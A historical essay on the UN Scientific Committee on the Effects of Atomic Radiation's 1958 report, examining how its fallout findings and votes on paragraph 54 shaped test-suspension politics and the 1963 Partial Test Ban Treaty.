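3. Any step that reduces people's exposure to radiation will benefit their health.
4. Such steps include avoiding unnecessary exposure from medicine, industry and other peaceful uses. They also include "the cessation of contamination of the environment by explosions of nuclear weapons".
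5. Effective control of all these sources requires national and international decisions that lie outside the scope of the committee's work.

The third step is firm, even though the chapter warns repeatedly about uncertainty. It follows from the assumption that even the smallest radiation dose can cause mutations, which means that any reduction in dose to the reproductive organs prevents some harm. The paragraph does not indicate how much harm, so readers who wanted to know how large the benefit of ending tests would be had to go back to the estimates, which had wide ranges.

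In the fourth step the members put tests alongside medicine and industry, as the testing states had wanted since 1955. They wanted doctors to avoid only "unnecessary" exposure, because an X-ray can help the patient, but they did not apply that qualifier to contamination from weapons. On health grounds alone this was correct, since fallout has no health benefit. The arguments for testing were military, and the committee had no authority to weigh them.

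This difference matters more when one compares paragraph 54 with the conclusions on genetics. In the latter, the committee recommended reducing exposure wherever possible and asked people to weigh the benefits and hazards of medical and industrial procedures. It did not mention weapons in that recommendation.

The members also wrote of ending contamination rather than ending tests. A government could in principle end contamination and keep testing, by exploding weapons where no fallout would escape or by designing weapons that produced none. Wadsworth had said in 1957 that American testing was moving towards weapons with much less fallout. Before he spoke, the Czechoslovak delegate had cited hearings in the US Congress to argue that no bomb was absolutely "clean". The distinction made little practical difference to most tests with the technology of 1958, but it allowed the United States to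 accept the paragraph without conceding that it should stop developing weapons.

### The Belgian draft

The compromise wording came from Belgium. A Belgian draft of the paragraph was circulating by mid-May 1958, almost four weeks before the final session. Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador, quoted from it in a telegram printed by the State Department. The draft's words about ending contamination are almost identical to those in the published report, though the paragraph was renumbered from 45 to 54.

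Lodge understood that the State Department considered this text the "best obtainable under circumstances in committee". The American government had therefore probably wanted something milder but expected that pressing for it would fail. Lodge predicted that people would read the paragraph as a call to suspend tests.

The Belgian draft gave each side something it needed. Opponents of testing got a statement, from scientists appointed by both blocs, that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health, though the text did not recommend ending it. The testing states got the reference to medicine and industry, and an explicit acknowledgement that governments would have to decide.

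Belgium was a plausible author for such a compromise. It was an American ally, had no nuclear weapons, and had supplied the committee's vice-chairman, Zénon Bacq. It abstained on both of the other proposals.

### The Soviet and Indian proposals

The Soviet Union wanted the committee to call for an "immediate cessation of test explosions of nuclear weapons". The members rejected this by 10 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions. India wanted the committee to declare that nuclear tests were then the main source of the rise in world-wide contamination. That proposal failed on a tie, with 5 in favour, 5 against and 5 abstaining.

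The N.Z. Press Association's report lists how each country voted. The United Arab Republic, which Egypt and Syria had formed in February 1958, held Egypt's former seat.

| Members | Soviet proposal | Indian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic | For | Abstained |
| India | Abstained | For |
| Belgium | Abstained | Abstained |
| Brazil, France, Japan, United States | Against | For |
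| Canada | Against | Abstained |
| Argentina, Australia, Mexico, Sweden, United Kingdom | Against | Against |

The footnotes recorded only the votes, so the members' motives have to be inferred. The vote on the Soviet proposal largely followed Cold War alliances. The ten members who opposed it were the United States, eight states with which it had defence treaties, and Sweden. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests at the end of March 1958, so a call for an immediate halt by all would have put pressure only on the Americans and the British. The United Arab Republic had another possible motive, its fear of the coming French test in the Sahara.

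Alliances do not explain every vote, however. India abstained even though it had opposed testing for four years. Japan, whose fishermen had been among the first victims of fallout, voted against. Whatever their own views on testing, both may have thought that a scientific committee should not tell governments to stop.

The vote on the Indian proposal did not follow alliance lines. Of the three states with nuclear weapons, the United States voted in favour, Britain voted against, and the Soviet Union abstained. France, which was preparing to become the fourth, also voted in favour.

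The content of India's proposal helps explain the American vote. It named the main source of a rise in contamination, which is a separate question from how large or dangerous the rise was. Wadsworth had already told the First Committee that all nuclear tests contaminated the atmosphere to some extent. The United States could therefore agree that tests were the main source and still maintain that fallout was a small part of people's total exposure. As reported, the proposal also did not call for tests to end. American officials may even have preferred a statement of fact to the Belgian wording about ending tests, although there is no direct evidence that they hoped to replace one with the other.

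Britain's vote is harder to explain on scientific grounds. The committee wrote in its chapter on physical data that environmental contamination came from nuclear explosions and that doses from radioactive waste and accidents were negligible at the time. If so, tests were almost the only source of world-wide contamination, and the five opponents can hardly have thought the Indian statement false. They more probably objected to singling out tests in the conclusions. Britain was testing hydrogen bombs that year and had an obvious reason to object.

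India's proposed declaration failed on a tied vote. The Soviet Union and its two supporters wanted tests to end, but they abstained, possibly because the Indian text asked for too little. A vote in favor from any one of them would have broken the tie.

### How the members could still be unanimous

Despite these votes, all fifteen members adopted the report as a whole. In December 1958, the Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert told the First Committee that the disagreement over paragraph 54 had mainly concerned how to interpret UNSCEAR's terms of reference and had not affected the members' unanimity on the scientific substance.

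The votes mostly support Sievert's account. A member could accept every dose estimate in the report and still reject the Soviet proposal, because it recommended an end to testing and the Assembly had not asked for recommendations about testing. Even the Indian proposal, a statement of fact, seems to have divided the members over what belonged in their conclusions rather than over what was true. Sievert's account is less convincing if it means that politics played no part, because members had to decide how far their mandate extended, and governments with different interests in testing tended to interpret it differently.

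The uncertainty of the science also made agreement easier. Members who disagreed about whether there was a threshold dose below which radiation did not cause cancer could accept the same text, because the committee left the question open. Its ranges were wide, such as the fortyfold one for genetic harm, so few members would have had to give up their own estimates. Having to agree on a single best figure could well have divided them.

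Footnotes helped with the remaining disagreement by printing the Soviet proposal beside the paragraph the majority preferred, so the Soviet Union could accept the report without abandoning its position. Governments could then choose which part to stress. Valerian Zorin told the First Committee that UNSCEAR had found it imperative to halt contamination from nuclear tests, and that the Soviet text had merely made the point "more forthrightly". He overstated the adopted paragraph, in which the members called an end to contamination beneficial and left the decision to governments.

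The First Committee unanimously approved a resolution on the report on 8 December 1958, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote five days later, according to the United Nations list of that session's resolutions. In the resolution, governments commended UNSCEAR and noted "with satisfaction" that its report had been adopted unanimously. The resolution did not mention nuclear tests.

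## Did the report calm the controversy or strengthen the case against testing?

If the 1958 report calmed the controversy, newspapers should have covered fallout less after its release, the debate should have moved from public platforms to expert meetings, and the testing states should have found it easier to continue. If it strengthened the case against testing, critics should have begun citing the United Nations in support, and each new test series should have done more political damage to the government responsible.

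The report could have both calmed the controversy and strengthened the case against testing, because a text that reassures diplomats may alarm newspaper readers. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all exploded weapons in 1958, which gave people reason to worry whatever a UN committee wrote. American government papers from that summer are useful because officials who knew the report was coming wrote down what effect they expected it to have.

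### Lodge's two telegrams

Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the United Nations, argued for each answer within two weeks in May 1958. On 2 May, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1259 From USUN*, he asked Washington to stop playing down fallout. He wrote that by "always belittling hazards", the United States had let the Soviet Union cast it as "the apologist for fallout", and that calling the danger "negligible" now did more harm than good. He wanted his government to publish its worldwide measurements regularly, explain the genetic effects in plain language and fully back UNSCEAR's scientific conclusions. He thought much of the public's fear came from a lack of facts, so candour would calm honest people and defeat the alarmists.

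By 14 May he was more pessimistic. In a secret telegram printed by the U.S. State Department, he predicted that the report would increase opposition to tests on health grounds, even though it put the hazards of testing at only a fraction of those from medical and natural radiation. He expected the public to remember the harmful effects, forget the comparison, and object to any danger from tests, however small.

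Lodge expected trouble because the evidence would carry more weight coming from the UN. Few of the facts were new, and many came from the US National Academy of Sciences. But the Academy had added qualifications about the security of the West, which a UN committee could not do, and Lodge thought the "UN imprint" would give the findings "world-wide attention and sanction".

He also went through the replies his government could make and expected each of them to fail:

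- It could say that it was developing bombs that would not contaminate the environment. But he had already noted on 2 May that carbon-14 gave the Soviet Union an answer to the "clean" bomb, since fusion explosions produce carbon-14 even when they leave few fission products.
- It could call some radiation an acceptable price for defending the West. But other countries thought the Americans were already ahead in nuclear weapons, and most of the military benefits were secret.
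- It could stress how uncertain the estimates were. Critics would answer that any error had to be on the safe side.

Lodge concluded that if Washington was moving towards suspending tests, it was "of overriding importance" to announce this before the report came out. He had been pressing for a change in the American position and may have overstated the danger to get one. But he was writing in secret to his own government, so he had no public audience to impress.

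### The release in August

Washington made no such announcement before the UN Secretary-General released the report on Sunday, 10 August. The next day *The Press*, a New Zealand newspaper, ran the N.Z. Press Association story under the headline "Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health". The story's first sentence attributed much the same claim about stopping "nuclear weapons explosions" to the committee. But the committee had written only of ending contamination, a distinction that had made paragraph 54 easier for the United States to accept.

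The story then quoted the paragraph almost in full, including the acknowledgement that control of radiation involved decisions outside the committee's work. It also reported the committee's warning that its estimates might exaggerate the hazards, but it left out the casualty estimates that Lodge had feared and the table comparing fallout with natural radiation. Readers learned that scientists from both blocs thought ending tests would be good for health, but very little about the size of the benefit. The story shows that an editor could easily take the report as an argument against testing, as Lodge had predicted, though a single agency story cannot establish how the world's press treated the report.

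The governments testing nuclear weapons did not treat the report as hostile. The Atomic Energy Commission commented on it favourably, and Harold Macmillan, the British Prime Minister, relied on it that year when he called the dose from fallout "minute".

### Why did Eisenhower offer to suspend tests?

In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations*, issued on 22 August, twelve days after the report's release, Eisenhower (1958) offered to negotiate a suspension of tests with the other states that had tested nuclear weapons. The talks could begin by 31 October, and the United States would then suspend its own tests for a year, provided the Soviet Union did not resume testing. It would extend the suspension year by year if an inspection system was working and other arms control measures were making progress.

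The idea of a U.S. testing halt was older than the UNSCEAR report, although the dates could suggest that the report prompted it. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* records a discussion in the spring of 1958, shortly before the Soviet Union suspended its tests. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles suggested announcing that the United States would stop testing for about two years after its next test series. American intelligence expected the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to announce a halt within days, and Dulles did not want to be caught unprepared.

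Pressure from abroad continued through the summer. On 16 May, two days after Lodge's second telegram, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission told Dulles that the government could promise to test only in ways that produced no fallout, if it thought this politically important. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958) does not connect his offer with the telegram. Greene's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (1958) records that on 10 July the two men discussed the "growing pressure" from other countries. Eisenhower was inclined to have the Commission fit any tests it really needed into the series then under way, because a political decision was probably coming soon.

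Eisenhower based his offer on the findings of a conference in Geneva. From 1 July to 21 August, scientists from eight Western and Soviet-bloc countries met there to study whether outsiders could detect secret nuclear tests. They agreed that a workable control system was technically feasible, which removed a long-standing American objection to a test ban. The Press' *Suspension of H-Tests* (1958), which reported the coming announcement, also mentioned the Geneva agreement and not the UN report.

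Officials nevertheless counted the UN report among the pressures on them. In early August, Herter sent Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, a staff paper by Philip Farley, who handled disarmament for Dulles (*Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter to the President's Special Assistant*). Farley listed the report's release and the approaching General Assembly among the "additional factors" that made a decision urgent. At a meeting a few days before the release, Dulles predicted that the report would bring "distorted but nevertheless unfavorable criticism" of the American position (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation*).

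The strongest evidence that the report was not decisive is a proposal that Dulles turned down. Willard Libby of the Atomic Energy Commission and the physicist Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, feared that public opinion would force a complete halt to testing. To avoid this, they suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union each limit the fission fallout they released beyond their test sites to the equivalent of one megaton a year, or that all countries agree to release none and test underground. The Commission's new chairman, John McCone, put forward a plan along these lines.

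If fallout had been the main problem, McCone's plan would have dealt with much of it with less military disadvantage than a suspension. Farley accepted that less fallout would mean less public concern about health, but he expected the Soviet Union to reject the plan, go on exploiting the issue and avoid inspection. The plan also would not stop other countries from developing nuclear weapons or freeze Soviet development while the Americans were ahead. Killian had at first agreed with the Commission, but he told the August meeting that the Geneva talks had changed the problem, which was no longer "one of radiation hazard".

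Dulles worried most about isolation. If the United States did nothing, he told the meeting, the world would see it as a militaristic nation trying to "go it alone". He expected no support from Japan, India or the governments he thought likely to come to power in Britain and West Germany. Fallout was one reason these countries objected to tests, so UNSCEAR may have added to the pressure indirectly. Dulles did not say that UNSCEAR's findings had changed his view of the danger.

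In *Message From Macmillan to Eisenhower*, Macmillan suggested a narrower step, suspending only tests that existing national systems could detect, perhaps those above 25 kilotons. He thought this would answer much of the public criticism on health grounds, because it would end all tests that put fission products into the stratosphere. In *Telegram Dulte 2 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*, Dulles replied that the suspension should not "imply acceptance of the health hazard", because then "we might have burned our bridges behind us".

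Eisenhower's statement does not mention health, fallout or UNSCEAR, and Dulles's letter suggests that this was deliberate. Dulles had a practical reason to leave health out. A government that paused its tests to help negotiations could resume them if the negotiations failed, but one that paused because tests harmed people would have to explain why the harm had become acceptable again. The omission is therefore poor evidence that health concerns had no influence.

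Eisenhower would probably have made much the same offer in August without the UNSCEAR report. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a White House discussion of when to announce it. Officials discussed the signing of the Geneva experts' report, the risk of a Soviet propaganda campaign and whether to allow explosions for peaceful purposes, but apparently not UNSCEAR. The UNSCEAR report increased the political pressure on a government that already had other reasons to make the offer.

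### The December debate

An American and a Soviet speech on 5 December 1958 show how differently governments could use the report. Valerian Zorin, for the Soviet Union, told the First Committee that, according to UNSCEAR's findings, tests at the present rate could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a generation. The UN General Assembly record does not show how he calculated this, but the upper estimates in the draft that Lodge had seen in May were 30,000 leukaemias and 120,000 major genetic defects a year, which also comes to 3.75 million cases over 25 years.

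If Zorin calculated it this way, he chose the top of each range. The lowest estimates in the draft would have given 75,000. He also seems to have left out the bone tumours he mentioned, since the draft's upper estimate of 170,000 a year would have raised his total to 8 million. The yearly estimates applied to the most heavily exposed generation. Under the assumptions in the UN working paper, fallout deposits would approach their highest level only after about a century of testing, so most people alive in 1958 would not have belonged to that generation. His figure was a possible outcome of very long testing under pessimistic assumptions, not a forecast for the next 25 years.

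Zorin also made charges of his own, saying that the United States tested in spring and summer, when winds and ocean currents carried the contamination towards Asia, and that Pacific islanders had absorbed large doses from rainwater, their only drinking water. He used the report to support the Soviet proposal for a permanent and unconditional end to tests. According to the record of his speech, he did not mention Soviet tests, although the Soviet Union had exploded a series of weapons that autumn.

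The American delegate, James Barco, repeated UNSCEAR's warning about "tentative estimates with wide margins of uncertainty" and noted that its table of doses closely matched the Academy's figures. He described the report as a guide for doctors, scientists, engineers and safety experts, and hoped that further research would help master the risks of peaceful atomic energy. According to the record, he did not mention nuclear tests or fallout.

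Other delegates drew on different parts of the report. Arthur Lall of India said that the report repeatedly emphasised an "imperative need" to reduce radiation levels. South Africa's delegate stressed how much of the hazard came from medical, industrial and other civil uses. Rolf Sievert of Sweden made points that supported both sides. He expressed doubts about the harm from very small doses, but he also reported that Swedish instruments had found five times as much radioactivity in the upper atmosphere as ever before. He said the Swedish public was "justifiably concerned".

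The resolution was uncontroversial. Twelve of the fifteen UNSCEAR members sponsored it, among them the United States, Britain, India and the United Arab Republic. It urged "all concerned" to take note of the views expressed in the report. A government could read this as support for the committee's statements about ending contamination, or ignore those statements. The argument over a test ban continued in other United Nations debates and in the negotiations that had begun in Geneva on 31 October.

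### A small fraction or a large toll

Barco and Zorin could have reached such different conclusions from the same science, because the UN working paper's estimate of genetic harm from one year of tests at the 1954–58 rate can be stated in several ways. With the working paper's population of 5 billion and its birth rate, about 71 million people would be born each year, and 1 to 4 per cent of them would have a serious hereditary condition even without the tests.

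| Genetic harm from one year of tests | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people affected, over all future generations | 1,140 | 45,600 |
| Number affected for every million people alive | 0.2 | 9 |
| As a share of the harm from one year of natural radiation | 5.3 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| As a share of one year's births with such conditions from other causes | 0.16 per cent | 1.6 per cent |

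Only the comparison with natural radiation avoids the fortyfold uncertainty about genetic harm. American officials could therefore cite a fairly certain percentage that sounded small, whereas the large-sounding number their opponents could cite was very uncertain. Lindee and colleagues write that the Atomic Energy Commission routinely pointed to natural radiation to make fallout seem normal. The comparison did help people judge whether to be afraid, since someone who already received 100 mrem a year had little reason to fear 5 more.

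Comparing fallout with natural radiation was less useful to a government deciding whether to test, because its decision would affect only the harm from fallout. If natural radiation caused 860,000 serious genetic cases a year, as the high estimate implied, adding 5 per cent to that radiation was not trivial. The total number of people harmed was more relevant to the decision, provided the speaker gave the whole range, but Zorin gave only the top of it.

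Barco's appeal to uncertainty was also weaker than it sounded, because it was open to the reply that Lodge had predicted in May.

### How historians have read the episode

Historians disagree about how international bodies such as UNSCEAR affected the politics of radiation. In a 2007 article on the global regulation of radioactivity, Soraya Boudia argues that political leaders used the expertise of such bodies to restore public trust. In her account, scientific committees helped make radiation a risk that governments could manage and the public would accept, and helped delay more radical measures, including a test ban.

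Lodge's first telegram fits Boudia's argument very well. He wanted to use UNSCEAR's authority to calm people "regardless" of what the United States decided about testing. The General Assembly's decision in November 1957 to wait for the report fits too, because it let the Americans turn down an international conference on radiation. In December 1958 delegates spent much of their time discussing which agency should study what, and approved a resolution that did not mention tests.

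But UNSCEAR did not protect testing as this account would suggest. Within a fortnight Lodge had concluded that its report would increase the pressure for a suspension, and his government offered one soon after publication. Boudia's argument works better for X-rays and nuclear power, because people could see some benefit in them and experts could set limits that allowed their use to continue. Lindee and colleagues describe a gradual shift, from the 1950s to the 1980s, from promising safety to managing risks in light of economic and political aims. Fallout was harder to manage this way because most of the people exposed to it got nothing in return.

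Nestor Herran puts more weight on secrecy. He argues that diplomatic tensions, the wish to watch other countries' weapons programmes and an interest in playing down the study of fallout shaped how UNSCEAR was set up and worked. The exchange between Dulles and Macmillan supports part of this, since Dulles did not want a public statement that conceded a health hazard, whatever he believed in private. The testing states also controlled much of the data.

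The report's outcome is harder to reconcile with successful concealment. The State Department regarded paragraph 54 as the best it could get, and Lodge expected it to damage American policy. The report and its working paper gave critics estimates of casualties and of the higher doses to people who lived on rice, along with a statement that ending contamination would benefit health. Herran is persuasive about what governments wanted and how they limited the committee's information, but those limits did not give the United States control over the committee's conclusions.

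In Toshihiro Higuchi's interpretation, as Lindee and colleagues summarise it, the United States and Britain at first dominated the standards for fallout and treated a certain amount of it as "permissible". Scientists, diplomats and citizens in other countries challenged that view, and it lost ground. This fits Dulles's worry in August 1958 that Japan and India would be among the countries to turn against testing. It also explains why the estimates for rice eaters mattered so much politically. They were evidence that a standard based on milk drinkers could understate the danger to much of Asia.

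The challenge, however, began well before UNSCEAR reported and continued afterwards. Asahi's *To Protect the People from Radiation* (1959) describes a Japan Science Council committee that was reviewing new exposure limits from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, a private body of experts. The Japanese scientists wanted a far stricter limit and emphasised hereditary harm. UNSCEAR had not settled how much radiation was acceptable, and its mandate did not require it to. UNSCEAR is better seen as one of the places where the older view lost support than as the cause of that loss.

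Lindee and colleagues ask what experts gain by presenting their work as impartial. They quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who in 2006 called UNSCEAR's reports "impartial, dispassionate and scientific". They consider this "hyperbolic" and argue that international bodies gained authority over radiation by claiming to be impartial, often with little or no input from the people exposed. They mainly criticize the IAEA, so their argument applies less directly to UNSCEAR.

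In 1958 this kind of authority was useful to both sides. Zorin could use UNSCEAR's estimates more effectively than he could have used a Soviet institute's, and Barco gained from the impression that a neutral body had confirmed the Academy's figures. Governments had chosen the committee's members, so there is good reason to doubt that it stood above politics. But even if the claim to impartiality was only partly true, it restricted the governments that relied on it, including the United States, which had praised UNSCEAR's integrity in 1957.

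### Different audiences, and later years

Higuchi's account fits the evidence on weapons tests better than the competing ones. UNSCEAR made testing somewhat harder to defend, mainly by lending international authority to concerns that many people already had. It calmed discussion most among delegates dealing with the committee itself, who could praise it and renew its work without agreeing about nuclear weapons.

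There is little sign that the report calmed the public. *Published Reports Related to Fallout and the Strontium Program*, a bibliography, lists a January 1959 article headed "Pauling Disputes Report That Fallout is Harmless". The chemist Linus Pauling was a leading critic of testing, and the dispute was evidently still news. Later in 1959, according to the United Nations record, a delegate told the General Assembly of "widespread concern" that nobody could yet assess the hazard accurately enough. By then the heavy fallout from the 1958 tests had also given people reason to worry, so UNSCEAR was not solely responsible for the state of public opinion.

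Critics of nuclear testing continued to use the UNSCEAR report for years. With it, they could argue that contamination harmed people in other countries without relying on the word of any one government. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee (now AALCO) placed extracts from the UNSCEAR report first among the appendices to its own 1964 report on nuclear tests.

Testing also remained a political liability. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, the American mission warned the department in 1961 that resuming tests without more preparation would bring a "severely damaging political reaction throughout world". That September Macmillan urged President Kennedy not to resume atmospheric tests without full consultation. According to a summary of his message in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, he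 wrote that only a small minority opposed testing because they opposed nuclear weapons, but many more felt a "legitimate anxiety" about their health.

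## What did the committee contribute to the 1963 test ban?

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. In a 2006 press release for the fiftieth anniversary of UNSCEAR's first session, the UN Information Service wrote that the committee's reports of 1958 and 1962 "laid the scientific grounds" on which governments had negotiated the treaty. The IAEA's *UNSCEAR* makes the same claim in nearly the same words. Neither text offers evidence, and the press release listed UNSCEAR staff as its contacts, so the claim is closer to the committee's view of its own work than to a historian's finding.

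There is almost no evidence that the negotiators worked from the committee's reports. The evidence is better that fallout was one reason governments wanted a treaty, and UNSCEAR had helped make concern about fallout respectable.

### Three years without tests

The three governments stopped testing late in 1958, following Eisenhower's offer that August, and none of them tested again for almost three years. Debris from earlier explosions kept coming down, and the General Assembly discussed fallout again on 17 November 1959. The UN General Assembly's *839th Plenary Meeting* (1959) records that Canada and ten other countries, including Czechoslovakia, wanted UNSCEAR to look for ways to collect more samples of air, water, soil and food by uniform methods. Countries with suitable laboratories would analyse samples for those without them. Canada offered to accept samples of each kind from 20 to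 25 foreign stations, and Japan made a similar offer. These arrangements were much less than an international monitoring service, but they could fill some of the same gaps.

The Czechoslovak delegate argued that the danger was greater than UNSCEAR had thought. New measurements suggested that half the debris left the stratosphere within one to three years, rather than six to ten, and he concluded that people then alive would receive five times the expected dose. The UN working paper's model does not support that conclusion. Even with a slow descent, about 80 per cent of the strontium would reach the ground before it decayed, so a faster descent could add at most a quarter to the total deposited.

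He had a better point about carbon-14, which Lodge had already seen as the weakness of the "clean" bomb. By the delegate's figures, a fusion explosion could produce about six times as much carbon-14 as a fission explosion of the same power.

In December 1959 Eisenhower's advisers discussed whether to end the moratorium. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based on the negotiating records and interviews with many of the participants, those who wanted to resume testing asked only for tests underground and possibly in outer space. Nobody argued for tests in the atmosphere, which Jacobson and Stein attribute partly to fear of the public reaction and partly to the officials' own consciences.

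### Testing resumes

The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961 and exploded about fifty devices in three months. Jacobson and Stein put the yield of the largest, exploded on 30 October, at 58 megatons, though later estimates are nearer 50. Either figure is more than three times the yield of Castle Bravo. The designers had used lead in place of a uranium jacket that would have raised the yield to 100 megatons or more. The lead reduced the fission products, but not the carbon-14 from fusion.

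President Kennedy ordered underground tests within days. He did not announce that the United States would also test in the atmosphere until March 1962, and those tests began in the Pacific that April. In the American debate before his decision, the physicist Edward Teller maintained that fallout "was not worth worrying about", while opponents of the tests took it much more seriously. Jacobson and Stein found little difference between the two sides' scientific analyses of fallout. The two sides disagreed about whether the harm was morally acceptable.

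Several years of scientific assessment by UNSCEAR and national bodies may well have narrowed the argument in this way, but Jacobson and Stein do not credit the committee with it. Kennedy, who was himself troubled by fallout, limited the series to tests he considered essential and that could not be done underground, and he told the planners to keep fallout to a minimum.

### The 1962 report

UNSCEAR's second full report, *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (A/5216), is dated August 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both testing again. It is 442 pages long, almost twice the length of the first. In it, the committee adopted dose commitment as a measure of fallout; the unendorsed working paper had already used this measure in 1958. Dose commitment suited a period in which governments stopped and started testing, because it included the doses still to come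 from earlier explosions.

Australia later quoted the main conclusions in its court case against France (International Court of Justice, *Request for the indication of Interim Measures of Protection*, 1973). On health, the committee was firmer than before about cancer and more careful about heredity. In 1962 it considered it clearly established that doses well below those causing immediate illness could occasionally lead to cancer and leukaemia, a claim it had qualified with "perhaps" in 1958. It now said it was "prudent to assume" that any dose, however small, causes genetic harm, because experiments had found damage at the lowest levels yet tested.

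The wording on weapons changed more. In paragraph 54 of the 1958 report, the committee had written only of ending contamination. In 1962 it wrote that "a final cessation of nuclear tests would benefit present and future generations", reasoning that no effective measures existed to prevent the harm from worldwide contamination.

The members thus no longer distinguished between ending contamination and ending tests. They also treated peaceful uses separately from weapons, asking only that exposure from peaceful uses be as low as practicable and justified by its benefits. The Soviet Union had proposed in 1958 that the committee call on governments to stop testing, but the members still did not do so.

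### Looking for the committee in the negotiations

Jacobson and Stein's history of more than 500 pages has two index entries for UNSCEAR. One is about the committee's creation. The other is about a speech in Geneva on 1 August 1962 by Alva Myrdal of Sweden, who proposed using existing weather and earthquake stations to detect secret tests. The General Assembly had asked UNSCEAR and two other organisations to study whether the weather stations could do this. The committee therefore appears in the negotiations as a possible helper in detecting explosions, not as a source of findings on health.

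Seismologists were the scientists who mattered most in the negotiations. Governments already agreed that they could detect most atmospheric explosions from far away. They disagreed about whether instruments could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and how often inspectors would have to visit the site. In December 1959 American, British and Soviet experts tried to settle the technical questions but agreed only on a short procedural report with four annexes, three of which gave the delegations' separate views. If the treaty negotiations had a scientific basis, it was this work on detection.

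UNSCEAR's findings could still have reached the negotiations through the people taking part. Arthur Lall of India and Valerian Zorin of the Soviet Union had both used the 1958 report in the First Committee and later represented their countries at the Geneva disarmament conference. Five of the eight non-aligned countries that joined the conference in 1962 (Brazil, Egypt, India, Mexico and Sweden) also had seats on UNSCEAR.

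On 25 July 1962 Brazil's delegate suggested concentrating on tests in the atmosphere and outer space, which he called the most dangerous and the most disturbing to "mind, body and nerves". Within weeks all eight countries supported a partial ban. Their governments had access to the committee's work, but there is no direct evidence that it led them to this position.

The American debate on ratification was mainly about military questions. When Secretary of State Dean Rusk appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in March 1963, the chairman said that critics were questioning the American proposals "from the standpoint of our national security" (US Senate hearing). In August, according to Jacobson and Stein, Teller told senators that the United States needed atmospheric tests to learn more about the effects of weapons and to develop a defence against missiles. The Joint Chiefs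 of Staff accepted the treaty on condition that the government adopted safeguards, and supporters promised to keep the weapons laboratories strong.

Congress also had American sources on fallout. The hearings published as *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout* contain upper estimates of leukaemia and bone cancer from the US Federal Radiation Council. UNSCEAR may well appear in the long record of the treaty hearings, but a passing citation would not show that it changed any votes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963) reports that the Senate consented to the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

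### Why 1963, and why a partial ban?

The idea of a partial ban was older than the 1962 report. Eisenhower had suggested one in April 1959, and the Western governments proposed versions of it again in 1961 and on 27 August 1962. The Soviet Union refused each time unless underground tests stopped too, at least temporarily. On 2 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dropped that condition, and the three governments agreed on a text in Moscow within ten days of opening talks on 15 July. The main thing to explain is therefore why Khrushchev changed his position. No new finding about fallout does so, but several other developments may have contributed:

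- **Verification.** Both sides said they preferred a ban on all tests. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered two or three, an offer it later withdrew. A partial ban needed no inspections.
- **The Cuban missile crisis.** In October 1962 the two countries came close to nuclear war, which gave both leaders a reason to seek some agreement. But the test ban talks stalled again that winter, so the crisis cannot be the whole explanation.
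- **China and the spread of weapons.** The Soviet quarrel with China became public just as the Moscow talks opened, and Khrushchev may have wanted to show that dealing with the West brought results. Kennedy worried that many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons.
- **Public opinion.** Protest abroad had made atmospheric testing costly for years. Inside the United States, according to Jacobson and Stein, the negotiations aroused little general interest except at a few dramatic moments.

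Fallout affected which kind of agreement could win support in Washington. In May 1963 Senator Thomas Dodd, a critic of Kennedy's proposed ban on all tests, introduced a resolution for a ban on tests that "contaminate the atmosphere or the oceans". He pointed out that the United States could monitor such a ban without inspectors on Soviet soil. Thirty-three other senators joined him. At about the same time, another senator's staff counted at most 57 votes for a ban on all tests, ten short of the two-thirds majority a treaty needed.

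In a television address on 26 July, Kennedy gave protection from fallout as one of four reasons for the treaty. He acknowledged that the number of people harmed might seem small to some, but said that even one lost life or one malformed baby should concern everyone. This reasoning depends on the view that even very small doses are harmful. UNSCEAR had given that view international backing, although Kennedy could have taken it from American geneticists.

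The UN's claim is therefore too strong. Paragraph 54 made it easier to defend a treaty partly on health grounds, but governments had the paragraph from 1958 and did not agree on a treaty until 1963. The evidence supports counting the committee's work among the background influences on the agreement, but does not show whether the treaty would have failed or come later without that work.

### A ban on contamination

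In the preamble, the three governments said they wanted "to put an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". They also named an end to all tests as a goal, but the binding articles were much narrower. Article I limited underground tests by the contamination they caused, forbidding any that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country where they took place.

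This wording is closer to UNSCEAR's of 1958 than to its wording of 1962. The drafters need not have borrowed it from the committee, because diplomats, scientists and senators had been talking about contamination for years. The treaty left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections, but since those tests spread little fallout, a treaty that permitted them could still meet the health objection.

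Some governments had foreseen the drawback. In October 1962 Ceylon's delegate told the First Committee that fallout was a secondary question, a by-product of the tests (UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1249th Meeting* (1962)). He argued that removing it could never be the main aim, because the search for more powerful weapons would continue under a partial ban. Bulgaria's delegate said that permitting underground tests would legalize the arms race and create the illusion of a solution. Burma's delegate feared that a partial ban would not last, since a country unwilling to pay for underground tests would not sit idle while its rival carried them out. None of the three mentioned UNSCEAR.

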